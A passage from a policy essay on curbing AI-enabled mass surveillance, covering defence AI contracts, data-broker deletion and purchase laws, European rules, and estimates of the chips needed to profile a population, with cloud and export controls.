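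OpenAI's arrangement is better on this point. Its models run only in the cloud, behind monitoring software that it controls and can update, and some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances. These employees could notice a thousand requests for Americans' home addresses, but they would find it harder to judge a request whose lawfulness depends on a classified legal opinion. They also could not tell the public what they had seen.

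OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, has questioned how easily it could do so, because a government contractor usually cannot end a contract when the government breaches it. She also asked which clause would take precedence if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use, since the contract allows all lawful purposes, and this is unclear from the published extracts.

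The agreement also excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. This is a substantial restriction because those agencies do much of the data buying. Laperruque asks whether they could get around it by having another part of the department run the analysis for them, or through joint task forces. The contract also applies only to the Department of War. The FBI and ICE, which have both bought Americans' location data, belong to other departments, so any limits on them come from OpenAI's general rules or from separate contracts.

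### The next supplier

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", and he was right. OpenAI signed within days of that meeting, and by May eight companies had access to the classified networks. One of them, Reflection, develops open-weight models, whose use a developer cannot monitor. Anthropic's refusal delayed the department somewhat and left it without a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities", but the department still had AI for analysing data.

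The refusal led to a public argument that drew attention to purchased data, and within three days OpenAI had a clause on the subject that its first contract lacked. It also showed other companies the risk of refusing. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and Lin concluded that the government had meant to make an example of the company. A smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, might not have refused.

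## Can rules on data and computing power make surveillance costly again?

When Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms, the department had a replacement within days. A law that binds every seller of data or computing power would be harder to get around than one company's policy. Data rules can raise the cost of collecting and joining records, and limits on AI chips can raise the cost of interpreting those records.

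A rule does most to prevent population surveillance when the cost it adds grows with the number of people watched, as the cost of following each person with five cars did in Bankston and Soltani's analysis. Its effect also depends on whose costs it raises, because a stalker, a foreign spy service and a country's own police get their records in different ways.

### Collecting less

If companies don't keep a record, nobody can buy, steal or demand it from them. After Google moved location histories onto its users' phones, police could no longer search them all at once. Police can still get a warrant and seize a phone, but each additional phone costs them about as much as the first.

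The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. A similar rule took effect in Maryland in October 2025, along with a ban on selling sensitive data such as precise locations. The Massachusetts senate has passed a privacy bill that, according to Epstein, would keep residents' data from federal authorities.

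Such rules could stop Daniel Prewitt's weather app from sending his coordinates, since a forecast requires only his town. By Golle and Partridge's figures, rounding the coordinates to the county would hide a typical worker among tens of thousands of others, though a long trail of rounded points could still be distinctive.

Some services can't work without keeping records. A phone network has to track where each phone is, and an app for runners is useless without their routes. A government that wants more records can also order companies to keep them, as China does with its real-name rules.

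### Deletion on request

California's Delete Act lets residents use one request to ask every data broker registered in the state to delete data it has already collected about them. Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* counts four states that regulate brokers, of which only California has such a system. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, opened the system, DROP, in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August.

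A user proves that they live in California and enters a name, email address and phone number. They can also add a phone's advertising identifier or a car's identification number. The platform hashes each of these, as advertising companies do to match their lists. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), brokers download the hashes, compare them with hashes of their own records and delete any match within 45 days.

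The early results are good for the people who signed up. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that 99% of users had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by a hundred or more. Tobin (2026), writing in *The Fine Print* for a company that sells a privacy app, examines agency figures showing that over 600,000 people were using the platform by 24 November, with more than 200 deletions each on average, or about 120 million in total. But these users are only about 1.5% of Californians, so their deletions would barely affect an agency compiling files on the whole state.

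The platform may also miss the records that agencies most want. Rosemblat and Andrusov (2026), in *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, told the regulator's board that only a third of requests included an identifier for a phone, car or television by mid-July. A broker that knows a phone only by its advertising identifier cannot match it to a request that gives only an email address, so it could truthfully report that it found no record. The law also exempts public records and data that a company collected directly from the person, so a deletion request would not affect the property register that links a phone's home address to a name, or the running app's own copy of the routes.

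Nobody outside the brokers can yet confirm the deletions. Brokers report their own results, and Tobin notes that they may keep backup copies until they restore or use them. Independent audits begin in 2028. *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (The Markup, 2026) asks readers to help test whether brokers comply.

JD Supra's *California Privacy in 2026* puts the penalties at $200 per consumer per day, so a broker that ignored 600,000 requests could owe $120 million a day. But the state had brought only a little over a dozen cases against brokers by August, according to Governor Newsom's office's *ICYMI* (2026). One was against LocateSmarter, an Iowa company that demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out.

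The Act also makes brokers disclose who their customers are. Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) describes a public list of more than 500 brokers that shows which of them sold to the federal government, foreign adversaries or AI developers. The list gives outsiders some of the information that Sherman complains federal law enforcement does not publish. However, CalPrivacy warns in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that some brokers have filed incorrect entries.

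A request system leaves it to each person to ask for privacy. If brokers instead needed people's permission before selling their data, the other 98.5% of Californians would get the same protection, even if they had never heard of the platform.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Deletion works only on copies that somebody can find. According to JD Supra, Californian brokers must pass deletion requests on to partners they have shared data with and keep a list of people whose records they may not collect again. Those duties do little about copies that a foreign agency has already bought or a thief has stolen. In January 2025 hackers published a sample of tens of millions of location points from Gravy Analytics, the broker that sold to American agencies through Venntel. Deleting Gravy's own database would not remove those points from the hackers' sample.

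Copying data costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged, so a seller cannot tell how many copies a buyer has made. Storage is cheap too, since text files on every American would fit on one hard drive. AI models may also hold copies of a kind. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized many Reddit users from memory, and deleting their comments would not change a model that had already learned from them. If the developer had released the model's parameters, it could not get them back.

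Some personal data goes out of date. If a tenth of people move house each year, 59% of the addresses in a file are still right five years after its last update, and 35% after ten. Birth dates and records of who attended a past protest stay accurate. A ban on data sales would therefore make files more expensive to keep current, but at first it would have little effect on what a government already knows.

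### Limits on sale and purchase

Since April 2025, the Justice Department's bulk data rule has barred American brokers from selling sensitive data on Americans, above certain quantities, to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to companies and people under their control. For precise location data, the rule applies to more than 1,000 devices within a year. It covers even data without names, which makes sense because buyers can easily restore the names. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New Law and Regulations Expand California's Data Broker Oversight* compares the rule to California's new duty to disclose sales to foreign actors.

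The limit depends on quantity, so it hinders a foreign service that wants data on a whole population more than one that wants a particular officer's movements. Its effectiveness also depends on middlemen. A buyer in another country has to promise not to resell the data to the six countries, but an American broker may find it hard to check whether the buyer keeps that promise.

The rule does not stop American agencies from buying data. The agencies' own policies and a 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies govern those purchases. Just Security criticizes the framework because it lets each agency decide what counts as sensitive. Congress has come closest to a real limit with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban federal agencies from buying certain records they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the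 Senate never took it up.

Two newer bills contain a similar ban. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a warrant before the federal government buys Americans' data from brokers, according to a summary from Rep. Lofgren's office. The Washington Times (2026) describes the SAFE Act as narrower, though it would also close the data broker loophole.

Both bills also deal with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and their chances of passing depend partly on the fight over its renewal. Section 702 lets the National Security Agency collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans, without individual warrants. It expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

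*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, expects that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Because he supports the programme, his view is better evidence of the reformers' chances than their own optimism. Renewing it this winter without reforms would remove much of their leverage.

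A warrant requirement would restore the kind of cost that used to protect most people. If an application took an agent three hours, it would cost $150 at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour. Warrants for 300 phones at a protest would cost $45,000, and warrants for 340 million people would cost $51 billion, not counting judges' time. A judge would also have to find a reason to suspect each person.

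That last condition is also the best argument against the requirement. Investigators often use bought data to find a suspect, for example by searching for phones that were near each of three burglaries, and at that stage they have nobody to name in an application. Under the requirement, they would lose a useful method. But the same search around three union meetings produces a list of union members, and the software handles both searches the same way.

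Since October 2025, Montana has barred its own agencies from buying such records without legal process. Like the federal bills, the law still allows private buyers to purchase them.

### What European law covers

The GDPR limits data fusion more directly than any American privacy statute, through its principle of purpose limitation. A company that collected Hanna Orlik's routes to show her how far she ran may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The principle makes combining data expensive for a company with European business to lose, but it has much less effect on one without, such as Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from websites to build a face-search service for police. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, and the company replied that European law did not apply to it.

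Governments face fewer restrictions, because the GDPR does not cover national security and a separate law with looser rules covers the police. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* notes that an agreement with the United States also allows commercial data to flow there from Europe.

The EU's AI Act adds bans on particular uses of AI, in force since February 2025. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or camera footage. It also forbids using only a profile of someone to predict that they will commit a crime, and inferring a person's politics or religion from biometric data such as their face. Police may use live face recognition in public only in listed cases, such as a search for a missing person.

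These bans cover camera surveillance much better than text analysis. A model that infers Orlik's politics from her forum posts uses no biometric data, so the ban on inferring politics does not apply. The Act also exempts any system used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs it, so an intelligence service could fuse records that a shop or a police department would be penalised for fusing.

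Germany's constitutional court went further in February 2023. Police in the state of Hesse used Palantir software to search several police databases at once. The court held that such automated analysis can produce new knowledge about people and so intrudes on their rights, even when police collected every record lawfully. It required lawmakers to limit the data the software may analyze, the methods it may use, or the crimes for which police may use it. Under the ruling, police need a separate justification for combining records, which American courts have yet to require for public or purchased records.

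### Scraping and walls between agencies

Websites can make automated copying, known as scraping, more expensive by requiring a login, limiting how many pages a visitor can open, or blocking visitors that behave like programs. Their legal protection is limited. An American appeals court found in 2022 that copying public LinkedIn pages probably did not break the federal law against computer hacking.

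Technical limits make each file more expensive for an outsider to compile, because a program like IcebergExplorer has to open many pages. But they also hinder reporters and academic researchers, and they barely hinder police who have the power to demand the records. The limits may also come too late. When several platforms ordered Clearview to stop copying their pictures in 2020, it already had about three billion.

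Legal barriers between agencies apply to records a government already holds, and they are the only rules here that mainly make records harder to combine. Austria builds such a barrier into the records themselves by giving each person a different number in each area of government, such as tax or health. A one-way formula derives these numbers from a secret one, so an official who has Orlik's tax number cannot use it to compute her health number.

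The formula stops exact matching on the numbers, but record-linkage software will still join the files if both contain her name and date of birth. The numbers therefore help only if a law also keeps the files apart. The government that such a law restrains can order its agencies to share the files anyway, as Trump did in March 2025. In the tax case, the judge ruled only after the addresses had gone to ICE.

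### How many chips would it take?

Restricting chips may work better than restricting data, because governments cannot copy chips and only a few companies make the best ones. How much chip restrictions would limit surveillance depends on how many chips each kind of surveillance needs.

DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each server in its own service, with eight Nvidia H800 chips, processed about 73,700 input tokens a second or generated about 14,800 output tokens. That is roughly 9,200 input tokens a second per chip, though more than half of the input was stored from earlier requests, which made it quick to process. A smaller model on a newer chip would be faster, so 10,000 tokens a second is a reasonable round number. A chip working at that speed all year would process about 315 billion tokens.

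| Work over one year | Trillions of tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts of a million three-minute phone calls an hour | 5 | 17 |
| One text file on each of 340 million people | 192 | 610 |
| The same files, rebuilt every month | 2,300 | 7,300 |
| One frame every ten seconds from 100 million cameras | 315,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first row assumes about 600 tokens a call. Transcribing the calls would take more computing than reading the transcripts. Assuming the transcription software runs 200 times faster than speech, it would need another 250 chips.

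The estimate of 610 chips for text could easily be too low by a factor of three. The files would take about 1,700 chips at DeepSeek's speed for text it had not stored, about 4,000 tokens a second per chip, if a tenth of the tokens were written rather than read. That is still a tiny number for an industry that has put over 100,000 chips in single data centres. At a guess of $30,000 a chip, 610 chips would cost $18 million, and they would draw less than a megawatt.

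Constantly analyzing video from a whole country would take far more chips. A million would cost around $30 billion and need about 1.3 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Few governments could get that many without the chipmakers' cooperation, so a limit on chips might restrain this kind of surveillance.

Even that restraint weakens if a government watches only some cameras. Watching the 1% of cameras in a restive region would take 10,000 chips. The number of chips needed will also fall. If it dropped 40% a year, the slowest of the published price trends, a million chips would become 130,000 in four years. Face recognition and number-plate reading already run on far cheaper hardware, as they did at Xinjiang's checkpoints in 2017.

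### Why training thresholds miss this use

Laws that regulate AI by computing power usually count the operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. The assumption that more training makes a model more dangerous is plausible when the danger is help with weapons, but compiling files on people takes only a model of ordinary ability, run many times.

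Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the code of the Qianyue surveillance tool, took an estimated 7 × 10^23 operations to train, about a fourteenth of the European threshold. The estimate is the product of 8 billion parameters, about 15 trillion tokens of training text, and roughly six operations per parameter per token.

Counting the computation used to run models would not help much. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so compiling files on every American with Llama 3.1 8B would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is also below the threshold. A model that small would probably compile poor files. Using a model four times the size would just exceed the threshold, but so would running any chatbot with a few million regular users.

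### Checking who rents the chips

A government or company without its own chips can rent them from a cloud provider, which could check its customers as a bank does. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal also required reports on customers who trained large models, but not on those who only used one. Renting 610 chips at $3 an hour each would cost $16 million a year. A customer spending that much would be valuable to a provider but not unusual, and could divide the rental among several providers.

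A cloud provider can withdraw services once it learns they are being used for surveillance, as Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli intelligence unit show. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. According to the reporters, the unit's staff described the project's goal as "a million calls an hour". Microsoft had announced in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the report it opened a second review, and on 25 September it said it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

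In its review, Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the report by examining its own business records, without opening the customer's files. This is encouraging because it means a provider may be able to investigate without reading everyone's data. But Microsoft had not detected the project itself, and it acted only after people with inside knowledge had talked to reporters. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article. The unit lost some time and a supplier because of the withdrawal, but the recordings survived. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

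### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, changing the limits several times. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

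Such controls can slow the development of new models. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. But police can compile files on a population with a model that Moonshot or DeepSeek has already released, running on a few hundred chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the low estimate is 16 times the number needed to compile the text files.

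Export controls also depend on foreign policy. They target US rivals, but Washington may approve sales to other authoritarian countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Both bought them to build AI industries, but compiling text files on 340 million people would take less than 2% of either order.

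### Is watching computers also surveillance?

Critics of computing rules object that a provider or regulator would have to examine what the provider's customers do to find out who is profiling a population. Hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties also rent servers. A system that let officials inspect their work would give a government the access to private records that the rules were meant to prevent, and an authoritarian government would probably use it first against its critics.

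The strength of this objection depends on what the checker sees. A provider already knows who pays and how many chips they use, so recording that adds little intrusion. But it also reveals little, because 610 chips compiling files look much like 610 chips answering customers' questions. Someone would have to read the prompts to tell them apart, and then the objection seems decisive against a general rule. A targeted inquiry like Microsoft's is much easier to defend because it starts from a specific allegation and uses business records.

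A regulator could find million-chip systems without reading anybody's data, because they need as much power as a city and chip orders too large for the chipmaker to overlook.
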